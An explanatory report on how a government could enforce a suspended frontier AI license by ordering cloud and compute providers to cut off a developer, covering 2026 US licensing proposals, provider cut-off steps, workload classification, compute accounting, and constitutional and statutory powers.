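# Suspending an AI developer's license by cutting off its computing power

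## Licenses, suspension and who runs the computers

A license is permission that a government grants on conditions and can take back. Banks and airlines need one to operate. A frontier AI license would apply the same idea to companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A company would have to satisfy a regulator before doing certain things with a model, and the regulator could suspend the license if the company broke the conditions or the model proved dangerous. A suspension is temporary. The company keeps its staff, data and model, and may resume when the regulator lifts the order.

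A regulator can try to enforce a suspension by ordering the developer to stop (a developer order). It can also order the companies that supply the developer's computing power, or compute, to stop serving it (a provider order). Provider orders are possible because frontier models run on many thousands of accelerators, which are chips specialized for AI calculations, and developers often rent them. No government is publicly known to have cut off a frontier developer this way. The case for doing so rests on policy papers, on powers that governments already hold over cloud companies, and on the results when governments acted against other kinds of companies through their suppliers.

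### What a suspension would stop

The effect of a suspension depends on what the license covered. In training, the developer builds a model by running an enormous number of calculations over a body of data and adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers or actions. Some inference is internal, as when the company's staff use a new model for their own programming and research before anyone else sees it. The rest serves customers, who reach the model through an app or a programming interface.

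If a license covered only public release, a suspended developer could still train its next model and use the current one internally. A license that covered only training would stop work on the next model but leave the existing chatbot online. Regulators worried about a model that helps people build weapons would mostly care about public use. If they worry that a developer cannot control its own model, internal use matters at least as much, and a suspension would need to cover it too.

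A license can apply to a whole company or to a single model. Suspending a company's license stops everything it covered, including models nobody has complained about. Suspending one model's license is narrower, but somebody has to tell that model apart from the developer's other work on the same machines. A compute provider does not need to make that distinction if it closes the customer's whole account.

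### Where licensing stands in December 2026

No federal or state statute in the United States licenses frontier developers. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared nine state, international and industry frameworks and found the same few duties in all of them: writing a safety protocol, publishing at least a redacted version, assessing the model's risks and taking measures against them. A developer that meets these duties does not need a regulator's approval to train or release a model.

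Licensing had more support a few years ago. OpenAI openly advocated it in 2023, according to CSIS. California's S.B. 1047 would not have created a license, but it would have required the ability to shut a model down completely and placed obligations on compute providers as well as developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all dropped the shutdown requirement, and the laws that California and New York later enacted apply only to developers, not compute providers.

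On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the federal government early access to certain frontier models. The law firm Akin Gump noted in *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) that the final text cut the access period from 90 days in earlier drafts to 30 and expressly rejected mandatory licensing or preclearance.

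The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that licensing arrived anyway. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a preview for a small group of partners, saying it did so at the government's request. On July 8, the news outlet Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. In early August, the administration reportedly finalized its voluntary framework and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step amounts to a licensing regime, but argues that together they give the president control, without authority from Congress, over the standards a model must meet, who gets it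 early and when the public can use it.

The best evidence for this is OpenAI's own account of the GPT-5.6 launch, which leaves little doubt that a government request changed a release. The claim that OpenAI complied because it had watched what happened to Anthropic is an inference, though a natural one. CSIS reads the same months differently, treating the framework as voluntary and seeing a deregulatory administration running into the limits of its own policy. The argument is also hard to check, because the framework was still secret when Adam Conner, who wrote the think tank's article, returned to the subject in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists which models the framework covers among the things outsiders did not know.

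Even if the label is right, a license of this kind is awkward to suspend because it has no published conditions for a developer to breach and no public procedure for withdrawal or appeal. The Center for American Progress asks Congress to consider giving the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

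Several bills would give the government a similar power, but none is law. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe and let the company go to federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed those terms from Reuters before any text was public, while the extent of the power was still under discussion.

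In the first week of December two stronger proposals joined a revised version of a third, the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but they differ in what a suspension could reach:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one that creates licensing in the full sense. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so the permission at stake is permission to release.
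- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft, goes further into the company. Government evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment, and the regulator could require limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development, which would include training. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, while most other measures would wait 18 months.
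- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. A summary of the July version from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) makes "imminent catastrophic risk" the condition for an emergency order.

The powers that Hashim and colleagues describe apply to the developer or its model. If Congress passed one of these bills, the government would have a license it could suspend, but it might not be able to enlist the companies that run the computers.

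### From chip maker to user

The supply chain behind a chatbot begins with a few firms that design and manufacture accelerator chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI companies buy, and Google designs its own, known as TPUs. Data center operators install the chips in large buildings with the necessary electricity, cooling and network connections. The developer uses the machines remotely, commonly through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents raw computing capacity and runs its own software on it. Users usually don't know who runs the data center that processes their questions.

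"Data center operator" covers companies in quite different positions, and the differences decide what each could withhold.

| Kind of company | Who controls the building and power | Who controls the accelerators | What it could withhold from a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud company, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud | The cloud company, or its landlord | The cloud company | Rented machines, storage, network access |
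| Specialist AI cloud, such as CoreWeave | The AI cloud, or its landlord | The AI cloud | Much the same, with fewer other services |
| Landlord, such as Digital Realty | The landlord | The tenant | Space, electricity, cooling |
| Developer with its own cluster, such as Meta | The developer, or its landlord | The developer | Nothing: no outside company operates the machines |

A landlord can turn off the power to a hall of servers, but it does not run the computers and has no customer accounts to close. If the tenant is a cloud company with many customers, cutting the power would affect all of them.

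Real companies can also fit several rows at once. Google designs chips, rents out computing power, and trains models that compete with those of its tenants, which have included Anthropic. An order to cut off Anthropic would therefore go to a direct competitor, among others. That should make it easier to get compliance but harder to defend the order as neutral.

### How enforcement through compute became a proposal

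The idea grew out of export control. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes addressing this with a rule borrowed from banking. Compute providers would verify the identity of large customers, keep records, report high-risk customers to the government, and deny service to those the government named. The threshold for a large customer would be an amount of computation, which providers can calculate from the chip-hours they already bill for.

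They preferred this to a blanket ban on cloud access, which they thought would reduce American companies' market share and push China toward its own suppliers. Their other reason was that a provider can restrict or shut off rented compute at any stage, while a seller cannot recall an exported chip or control what the buyer does with it.

The 2023 scheme was narrower than a license suspension would need to be. Egan and Heim addressed the development of models but not the compute used to serve them to the public, which they mentioned only as a possible future policy tool. They also left open whether the scheme should cover technology companies that use their own compute internally.

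In February 2024, nineteen researchers, several of them at OpenAI, gave the idea a general theory in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024). They argued that a government can control hardware more easily than the other things AI depends on, such as data, algorithms and people. Large clusters are hard to hide because they need so much power and so many chips, and an outsider can measure how much computation they perform. A few companies dominate the key steps in making the chips. Hardware also has a property the researchers call excludability, which matters most for enforcement. An owner can keep someone away from a physical chip, whereas anyone who obtains a copy of an algorithm or a trained model can copy it again.

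Enforcement was one of three uses the authors saw for compute, along with giving governments a view of AI development and influencing who gets to build what. Their example enforcement mechanisms were mostly technical, including physical limits on how chips connect to one another, remote control built into hardware, and requirements that several parties consent before a risky training run can proceed. The authors differed considerably over which of these, if any, would be desirable. They all recommended safeguards, including leaving small-scale computing alone and using such controls only for risks that justify acting in advance.

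Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, turned from the chips to the companies that operate them. They compared compute providers to airlines, which must check who their passengers are and deny boarding in some cases, and to banks, which must act against illicit flows of money. They gave compute providers four roles:

- **Securer.** The provider protects the model's weights, the training data and other secrets from theft, with guards and locks as well as firewalls.
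- **Record keeper.** The provider keeps information on who used how much compute. It already collects much of this for billing.
- **Verifier.** The provider checks who the customer is and whether the customer's activity matches what it has reported, for instance whether a large job is training or inference and how much compute it consumed.
- **Enforcer.** The provider restricts or ends access for a customer that breaks the rules.

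Heim and colleagues include licensing among their examples of enforcement. A provider might turn away customers that lack a developer's license, refuse to run an unlicensed model, or help carry out a regulator's decision to deny a license. A milder step would be to slow a customer's access or limit certain workloads until approval arrives. Heim and colleagues separate enforcement from verification, since the grounds for cutting someone off may come from outside the provider, such as from a law enforcement agency. That separation suits a suspension, because the regulator decides that the developer must stop and the provider does not have to discover or judge the violation.

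A provider that has never verified its customers may not recognize a suspended developer that rents machines through a subsidiary. Heim and colleagues warned that a developer could split its work among several providers to stay under a threshold. They wanted providers to report in a standard form so that someone could add up the developer's work across them.

They assumed that rules on developers would exist and asked how compute providers could complement those rules by helping to enforce them. The paper therefore does not support the view that a government can skip the developer and deal only with the cloud provider. They expected providers to act as enforcers only "in some cases", and described their proposal as a conceptual model that was not ready to implement. They also wanted it to cover companies that supply compute to themselves, so that a technology company could not escape by calling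 its use internal. The United States still lacks the relevant rule, a developer license that a regulator can suspend.

### The argument in premises

Put together, these papers support an argument that their authors never state in quite this form:

1. Frontier AI needs a great deal of compute, both to train a model and to serve it to the public.
2. Few companies supply compute on that scale.
3. Those companies can withhold it from a particular customer.
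4. Therefore a government that orders them to withhold it can enforce a suspension, even against a developer that refuses to stop.

The first premise holds best for training and for serving millions of users. It is much weaker for internal use, because a small team running a finished model needs only a small fraction of the public service's capacity. Sastry and colleagues also listed better algorithms, better hardware, and small but dangerous specialized models among the limits of any policy based on compute.

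Heim and colleagues found that the cloud computing industry had consolidated because large operators have lower costs. Even so, a developer that rents from three companies will keep running until all three cut it off. Enforcing a suspension this way looks feasible when the developer is an ordinary tenant, since providers already routinely revoke customers' access, but providers can't cut off machines that the developer owns and operates itself.

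The conclusion also depends on two assumptions missing from the premises. The government must have legal authority over the provider, and the developer must be unable to find replacement compute before the cut-off hurts it. On the second, Heim and colleagues say the success of their scheme depends on adoption by many countries, because AI work could otherwise move to places with looser oversight. The next sections test each premise and both assumptions, beginning with what a provider can physically and contractually do to a customer it has to drop.

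## What a provider does when it cuts off a developer

Cloud companies routinely close accounts, but a frontier developer is an unusual customer because it may have a half-finished training run on the machines and a chatbot that other businesses have built into their products. The steps below are inferred from how cloud services work, not from any company's documented procedure.

### A full cut-off, step by step

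A regulator's order names a company, but a provider keeps its records by account, so the provider must first work out which accounts are the company's. Some may be registered to a subsidiary, or to an employee who signed up with a company card. The provider can search billing addresses, tax identifiers, payment details and the IP addresses used to log in, though Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of this. For the largest customers, they suggest adopting "enhanced due diligence" from banking, where a bank may commission a report on who ultimately owns a client. The regulator could reduce the guesswork by listing the subsidiaries it knows of.

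Resellers make it harder to match a developer to the machines it uses. A reseller buys capacity from the provider and rents it out under its own name, so the provider may not know who is using the machines. Closing the reseller's account would also cut off all its other customers, so the provider would have to pass the order on and rely on the reseller to find the right machines. Large developers are easier to find because very few customers rent tens of thousands of accelerators, so the provider can start its search with its biggest tenants.

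Once the provider has a list of the developer's accounts, it can refuse them new capacity. This takes little effort and is easy to undo. Providers rent some machines on demand, billing by the second or the hour, and others through reservations that last days or months. The provider needs to block both kinds of rental, including any reservation that has not started yet.

The sensible next step is to block large outbound transfers before the developer hears that anything is wrong. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A connection of 100 gigabits per second can copy that in under three minutes, and one a tenth as fast takes less than half an hour, so a developer with a morning's notice could move its model to another provider. The chatbot also needs an outbound connection while it is still running, but its text answers are tiny compared with a weights file,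 so a limit on volume could block the weights and let the answers through. Providers already meter this traffic, and sometimes bill for it. The block achieves little if the developer keeps a copy elsewhere, as a careful company would.

The provider can then stop the training jobs. It can turn the machines off, or warn the developer and allow a few minutes for the run to save its state. Stopping inference affects more people. The provider could refuse new requests and let those in progress finish. Letting those finish matters more now that models carry out long tasks as agents, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's database may leave problems that the company has to fix.

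A provider normally finishes closing an account by deleting the customer's data. In a suspension it has to disable that deletion, because the developer may get its license back and the regulator may want the usage records as evidence. Somebody also has to pay for the storage in the meantime.

Finally, the provider confirms to the regulator that the cutoff is complete. It can check that the accounts have no active machines, that billing has stopped and that the power draw of the developer's part of the data center has fallen. The confirmation covers only the accounts that the provider found at the start. If the provider missed a subsidiary, the confirmation will be accurate for those accounts, but the developer will still be running machines through the subsidiary.

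### Slowing, capping or stopping part of the work

A regulator may want a milder measure than a full cut-off. The options differ in how much the provider has to know about the developer's workloads (separate computing tasks, such as a training run).

| Measure | What the provider does | What it has to know | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full termination | Closes every account | Which accounts are the developer's | Nothing at that provider |
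| Throttling | Slows the machines or the links between them | Which accounts are the developer's | All its work, at lower speed |
| Cap on total compute | Limits the chip-hours used in a given period | Chip-hours used, including at other providers | A free choice of how to spend the allowance |
| Stopping one workload | Turns off a particular training run or model | Which machines are doing that work | Everything else |

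Throttling hurts training badly because the chips in a large run constantly exchange results and have to wait for the slowest one. Throttling a chatbot makes it respond more slowly or serve fewer users, but doesn't make a dangerous model safe.

One weakness of a cap is that the developer decides what to give up, and it might well shut down its free chatbot to keep training its next model. A cap also requires somebody to add up usage across providers, who may be reluctant to share customer data with competitors. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) suggested using a cryptographic technique called private set intersection, so that each provider would learn only whether a customer close to the threshold was also using a lot of compute elsewhere.

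### Why one model is harder to stop than an account

Heim and colleagues found that a provider in 2024 could not stop a particular model without looking directly at the customer's code or data. To the provider, a model is a file on a rented disk. The developer can load it onto any of its machines, rename it, or run it next to a model that the order doesn't cover. It can also train the model a little further, which changes the weights and raises the question of whether it is still the same model. The provider could ask the developer which machines run the suspended model and turn those off, but it would then be relying on the cooperation that a provider order was supposed to make unnecessary.

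A developer can disable particular models more easily than its provider can, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, while its other models stayed available. Anthropic could do this because it controls the software that sends each request to a particular model. It evidently could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones.

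Some cloud companies sell access to the developer's model themselves, as Amazon does with Anthropic's models through a service called Bedrock. Such a company lists the model by name and sends customers' requests to it, so it can withdraw that one model and leave the rest. But the machines may be running in the cloud company's own name, so an order that told Amazon only to close Anthropic's accounts might leave Anthropic's models on sale in Bedrock. A suspension order would need to cover services that sell ready-made models explicitly. Heim and colleagues left these services outside their definition of a compute provider, though they thought the same roles could extend to them.

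Confidential computing may eventually help with models that the developer runs itself. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) describes it as a way to restrict information to particular parties and purposes through a secure, hardware-based enclave, or "trusted execution environment". The enclave keeps code and data hidden even while the chip is processing them. The hardware can also produce a signed statement of what the enclave contains, which is called attestation. A developer could use attestation to prove that a machine was running an approved model without handing over the weights.

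Nvidia's H100 accelerators and data center processors from AMD and Intel already have such enclaves, but Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had fully validated this use of them in production. The customer also has to take part. A provider could require proof from every machine and turn off those that didn't supply it, but this would demand much more of the developer than an order about one model suggests. Confidential computing does not prevent a full cut-off, since a provider can turn off an enclave like any other computer.

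### What providers can see

Providers know a good deal about how customers use their machines but normally very little about what the machines are calculating. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial compute providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and examined the privacy policies of large and small ones. All the providers need billing data, which covers the type and number of chips and the hours of use. A customer can hardly falsify this data, because the provider generates it. Providers also commonly collect data on power consumption and the traffic between machines, to keep the equipment working properly. Some record how busy each chip and its memory are.

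Providers don't normally inspect a customer's code, training data or weights. Under the terms of service that Heim and colleagues reviewed, a provider looks at customer data only with permission, to keep its systems working, or when the law requires it.

Even from this outside view, a provider can learn a lot about a very large customer. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to keep tens of thousands of accelerators busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little communication with the internet. A public chatbot should look different, because its load rises and falls with usage and it exchanges data with users all day. If a developer keeps training and inference in separate clusters, the provider may be able to tell which is which from the contract and the network traffic alone.

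### Telling training from inference

When AI work and other work share machines, the provider needs a way to tell them apart. Heim and colleagues cited a promising result in which classifiers distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. The data came from an MIT research cluster of 224 machines, each with two Nvidia V100 chips. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers ran 3,430 jobs with common neural networks, labeled them by hand and recorded readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Their best classifier reached 93% using a minute of data from the middle of each job. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream Machine Learning* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) reports the 95% result, which used summaries of each full recording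 instead.

These classifiers had to name the kind of neural network, such as the image model ResNet or the language model BERT. Every labeled job was a training job, so the 95% figure is no evidence that a provider can tell training from inference, which is the distinction a regulator would care about.

The figure may also slightly overstate how well the classifier performs. Because many jobs used several chips, there were 19,481 recordings. Weiss and colleagues split these into training and test sets, apparently without keeping recordings from the same job together. If so, the test included jobs that the classifier had partly seen in training.

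Heim and colleagues had doubts about applying the result to commercial clusters. The researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, so the software and data were more uniform than a provider's customers would supply. The tests covered few hardware configurations and scales. A 5% error rate could also be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia GPU and read nine built-in measurements once a second. Their classifier distinguished training from inference and other work with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly labeled about 3% of the other work as training.

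This should be possible because training a model on a given amount of text takes roughly three times the energy of running the model on it. Inference only passes data forward through the network, while training also works backward to calculate how to adjust the weights, and the backward part takes about twice as much computation as the forward part.

Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at once, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a test on only one, so there are still no results from clusters of frontier size. A customer may also disguise its work. Even with an honest customer, a 3% false alarm rate would mean about 30 wrong flags in every thousand jobs that were not training. That is a serious problem for a provider screening every customer, but it matters less under a suspension order, because the provider has only one developer's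 machines to sort. It can ask the developer to declare what each cluster is doing, check the declarations against the classifier's results, and investigate where the two disagree.

### Counting the compute

Compute accounting means estimating how many arithmetic operations a customer has used. A regulator would need it to enforce a cap or check whether a developer had crossed a threshold in its license. The simplest method relies on billing data. The provider multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the time in use, and the utilization, which is the share of peak speed the work achieves.

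Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which an American executive order required developers to report their runs until its repeal in January 2025. Assume that an H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations per second, that utilization is 34%, and that the run lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Then:

- Each chip performs 989 trillion × 0.34, or about 336 trillion operations per second.
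- Over 90 days, each chip performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations.
- The run needs 10²⁶ ÷ (2.6 × 10²¹), or about 38,000 chips.

Heim and colleagues put the number at around 60,000 chips, also assuming 90 days and 34% utilization, but they did not state the peak speed they used. Their figure would imply a peak of about 630 trillion operations per second, well short of 989 trillion. At 989 trillion, a run needing 60,000 chips would have a utilization of 22%. The peak speed also depends on numerical precision, and a run that used less precise arithmetic could need far fewer than 38,000 chips.

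A provider can know exactly how many chip-hours it sold, here about 83 million, and still be far off in its estimate of the number of operations. It can narrow the range with counters on the chips, measurements of memory traffic and power readings. Heim and colleagues treat even the resulting estimates as an upper bound, because some of the operations may be unrelated to the workload. A regulator that wants a cap would do better to state it in chips or chip-hours of a given type, which a provider can verify from its own bills.

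If an order left a suspended developer with 1,000 H100s, for example, the developer would need more than nine years to perform 10²⁶ operations, on the same assumptions. It could still run many smaller experiments, or run a finished model for its own staff.

### What a paused training run loses

A developer can resume a stopped training run from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state. Developers save checkpoints regularly so that they can restart after a hardware failure. If the provider turns off the machines without warning, the developer loses the work done since the last checkpoint, which is on average half the interval between checkpoints.

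Developers save their progress at different intervals. If they save once an hour, an abrupt stop loses the 38,000-chip run an average of about half an hour of work, or 19,000 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that is $38,000, in a run that costs about $165 million. If they save once a day, the average loss is 12 hours of work, or a little over $900,000, which is still less than 1% of the run's cost. A few minutes' warning would reduce the loss to almost nothing, if the developer can save in that time.

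The delay harms the developer far more than the timing of the shutdown does. A 30-day suspension delays the training run by at least 30 days, and by longer if the provider has since rented the machines to someone else. The developer could also lose the whole run if the provider deleted its checkpoints and the developer had no copy elsewhere. A provider therefore needs to be much more careful about the stored files than about exactly when it turns off the chips.

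### Does a cut-off invade privacy?

The main constitutional objection to using compute providers this way concerns monitoring. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, a Note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, compares such monitoring to the long dispute over encryption backdoors, in which governments wanted technology companies to build a way into their customers' encrypted data. Lu argues that compelled government access to user data through compute providers may be an unconstitutional search under the Fourth Amendment. The amendment restrains the government and not private companies, but a provider that searches on the government's orders may count as its agent. Lu also argues that forcing providers to build decryption tools would be compelled speech under the First Amendment, on the view that writing software is a form of expression.

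The obvious reply to the search argument is the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose their constitutional claim to privacy in information they give to a company. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* traces the doctrine to a 1976 Supreme Court decision about bank records and notes that the Court limited it in *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018. The Court limited it further in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026, after Lu wrote, and the National Law Review's *Chatrie + the Shrinking Third-Party Doctrine* (2026) advises companies that hold customer data to take note. The trend favors Lu, but *Carpenter* was about records that reveal a person's movements, and records of a company's chip-hours look much more like the bank records in the 1976 case.

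An order to close a named developer's accounts mostly avoids the problem. The provider works from its own customer records and does not open the developer's files. The government learns that the accounts are closed, and perhaps how many machines they used. Nobody needs a decryption tool, so the compelled speech argument does not apply. Heim and Egan similarly argued that export controls on rented compute need not sacrifice privacy, because providers already collect usage data for billing.

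That answer gets weaker as the order gets more selective, because an order that disrupts less of the developer's business can require the provider to learn more about its work. A provider still needs only billing data to enforce a cap on chip-hours. To stop training but allow inference, it may need continuous readings from the chips, which reveal something about the customer's work but not its content. To stop one named model, it might have to look at the customer's files or demand proof from inside an enclave, and Lu's objections then regain much of their force.

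Even if nobody inspects anything, a limit on computation raises another constitutional question, which is whether it also limits speech. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a 'Right to Compute'?* considers a hypothetical ban on training or using models above a certain size. Defenders of such a ban would say that it regulates computation, not expression, and that using a large model is not necessarily expressive. This argument seems more convincing for a training run than for a chatbot that millions of people use to write and look things up.

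The other question is whether the cutoff seizes the developer's property. The Fourth Amendment covers seizures as well as searches, and to identify a seizure the Supreme Court usually asks whether the government has meaningfully interfered with someone's possession of their property. Turning off rented machines takes nothing the developer owns, although it may break a contract. Locking the developer out of its own weights and data looks much more like a seizure, which the government would have to justify as reasonable. A regulator could avoid that argument by letting the developer collect its files, but the developer could then load them onto another company's machines.

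## What governments can already order cloud providers to do

As of December 2026, neither US nor EU law clearly lets authorities order a cloud company to drop a domestic AI developer. The US government has strong powers over foreign customers, and a few older laws might be interpreted to cover American ones. EU authorities can take a model off the market, but they have to act through the developer or the websites and apps that offer the model.

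| Power | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (US) | Anyone under US jurisdiction, including cloud companies | A declared emergency over a threat from abroad | Property in which no foreigner has an interest |
| Defense Production Act (US) | Companies in the United States | A need of the national defense | Nobody has tried it as a way to cut off a customer |
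| Customer-identification rule proposed in 2024 (US) | US companies that rent out computing | Malicious cyber activity by foreign customers | American customers |
| Federal Rule 65(d)(2) (US) | People who help a defendant break an injunction | An injunction against the developer | Conduct that the injunction does not forbid |
| All Writs Act (US) | Outsiders closely connected to a court case | A case already before the court | Unreasonable burdens, and perhaps powers that Congress has declined to grant |
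| Export rule of November 2026 (US) | Exporters of chips and operators of overseas data centers | Large amounts of compute for China-linked companies | American customers, and data centers in the United States |
| AI Act, Article 93 (EU) | The developer of a general-purpose model | A breach of the Act or a serious systemic risk | Compute providers |
| Regulation 2019/1020, Article 14(4)(k) (EU) | Operators of websites and apps, then internet companies | A serious risk that nothing else can remove | Training and internal use |

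### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the legal basis for most American sanctions. Once the president has declared a national emergency, he can block or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". The Treasury Department can then, in effect, order American cloud companies to cut off a foreign AI developer by adding the developer to its list of blocked persons. The companies normally have to stop serving a listed developer at once, and they face criminal penalties if they willfully continue.

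The emergency power is much harder to use against an American developer. The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, which is hard to argue about a model that is dangerous because a company in San Francisco trained it badly. The requirement of a foreign interest in the property is easier to meet than it looks. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, a charity incorporated in Illinois, because what mattered was who benefited from the property, not where the charity was incorporated. Frontier developers have foreign investors, such as the Japanese company SoftBank at OpenAI, and a government lawyer could argue that a large shareholding is an interest in the company's property. But the government had accused Global Relief of supporting terrorism abroad, so it could cite a foreign threat.

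IEEPA also does not let the president regulate "informational materials", even in an emergency. In 2020 federal judges relied on this exception when they blocked an order that would have barred American companies from hosting TikTok. A developer could make the same argument for a chatbot that produces text and images, but the argument would be harder to make for a training run.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is probably the best candidate for an existing authority to cut off a developer's computing power, and it does not require a foreign connection. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities to promote the national defense. The Commerce Department's regulations under the act allow directives that stop a company from using selected services or facilities, or divert them to another purpose. On a literal reading, the president could direct a cloud company to reassign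 accelerators from one customer to the military.

Congress passed the act to get scarce supplies to the people who needed them for defense. An order that left the chips idle would be hard to justify on that ground, so the government would have to say it needed this developer's computing power for something else. Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Cold War. Congress also renews the act for only a few years at a time, so the power can lapse.

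### The customer-identification rule

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers that trained large models with potentially dangerous capabilities. Of the proposals so far, this one most resembles a provider order. It was close to the know-your-customer scheme that Egan and Heim had published a few months earlier.

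*Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch and Fist, 2024) highlights the proposal's "special measures", which would let Commerce order American providers to restrict a particular foreign customer or every customer in a particular country. To restrict a single customer, Commerce would need to find that the customer had a pattern of using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. To restrict a country, it would need to find that a significant number of foreign persons there used or resold the services that way. Providers would have 180 days to comply, and the restriction would end after 365 days unless Commerce extended it.

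Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version. The duty to report AI training came from the executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks and special measures came from an order he signed in 2021 under IEEPA, so they did not depend on the revoked order.

A final rule would be of little use for suspending a domestic license. It would apply only to foreign customers, and a developer can build a dangerous model without attacking anyone's computers. The 180-day deadline is also far too long for an emergency, since a developer could complete two 90-day training runs in that time. Welch and Fist's article, in an aside, calls the timetable "pretty lax". Commerce did say that before imposing a restriction, it would consider whether the restriction would put providers at a competitive disadvantage.

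### Court orders

A federal court can sometimes bind a company that nobody has sued. The government would first have to sue the developer and win an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. Under Rule 65(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction binds three groups once they have actual notice of it: the parties; the parties' officers, agents, employees and attorneys; and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them. A cloud company would normally have to fall into the last group, and a court could then punish it for contempt if it helped the developer break the injunction.

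Courts have disagreed about how much an internet company must do before it counts as helping someone violate a court order. In *Arista Records v. Tkach* (2015), a federal judge in New York held that an order against the operators of a music piracy site also bound Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds them up. Cloudflare knew about the order and was still serving the site. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a federal appeals court in Chicago declined to bind a website that refused to take down defamatory posts after a court had ordered the users who wrote them to do so. The court did not treat the website's inaction as help.

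A provider running a suspended developer's training job looks more like Cloudflare, because it supplies electricity and working chips for as long as the job continues. If a court ordered the developer to stop training and the developer carried on, the government would have a good argument that the provider had to stop running the job.

Getting an injunction in the first place is harder, because the developer must have broken some law. If a developer files the documents and reports required by state frontier AI laws, a court has no grounds to stop its training. Rule 65 could therefore extend a future order against a developer to the companies that supply its compute, but it cannot substitute for a licensing law, which does not exist.

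The All Writs Act of 1789 is vaguer. It lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction, including orders to people or companies that are not parties to the case. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed. The Court noted that the company was not far removed from the case, that helping would be little burden, and that the FBI could not do the job without it.

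A provider would probably meet the first of these tests, since the developer would be using the provider's machines to defy the court. It is less clear whether the order would burden the provider too much. Closing an account is technically easy, but a frontier developer may be worth billions of dollars a year to its provider.

The larger obstacle is that a court can use the act only to support a case it already has, so the government can't use it to start one. Judges may also refuse to use the act to order something that Congress has considered but not enacted. In 2016 a magistrate judge in Brooklyn gave that as a reason for not making Apple unlock a drug suspect's iPhone. Congress is now considering the AI Kill Switch Act and several similar bills, so a cloud company could make the same argument.

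### Why renting a computer was not an export

The US government has most often tried to influence who gets computing power through export controls. These apply to "items", meaning goods, software and technology. The government can require a license when someone sends an item out of the United States, moves it between foreign countries, or transfers it within a foreign country. For most of the history of cloud computing, the Commerce Department did not think that renting a computer to a foreigner counted as any of these.

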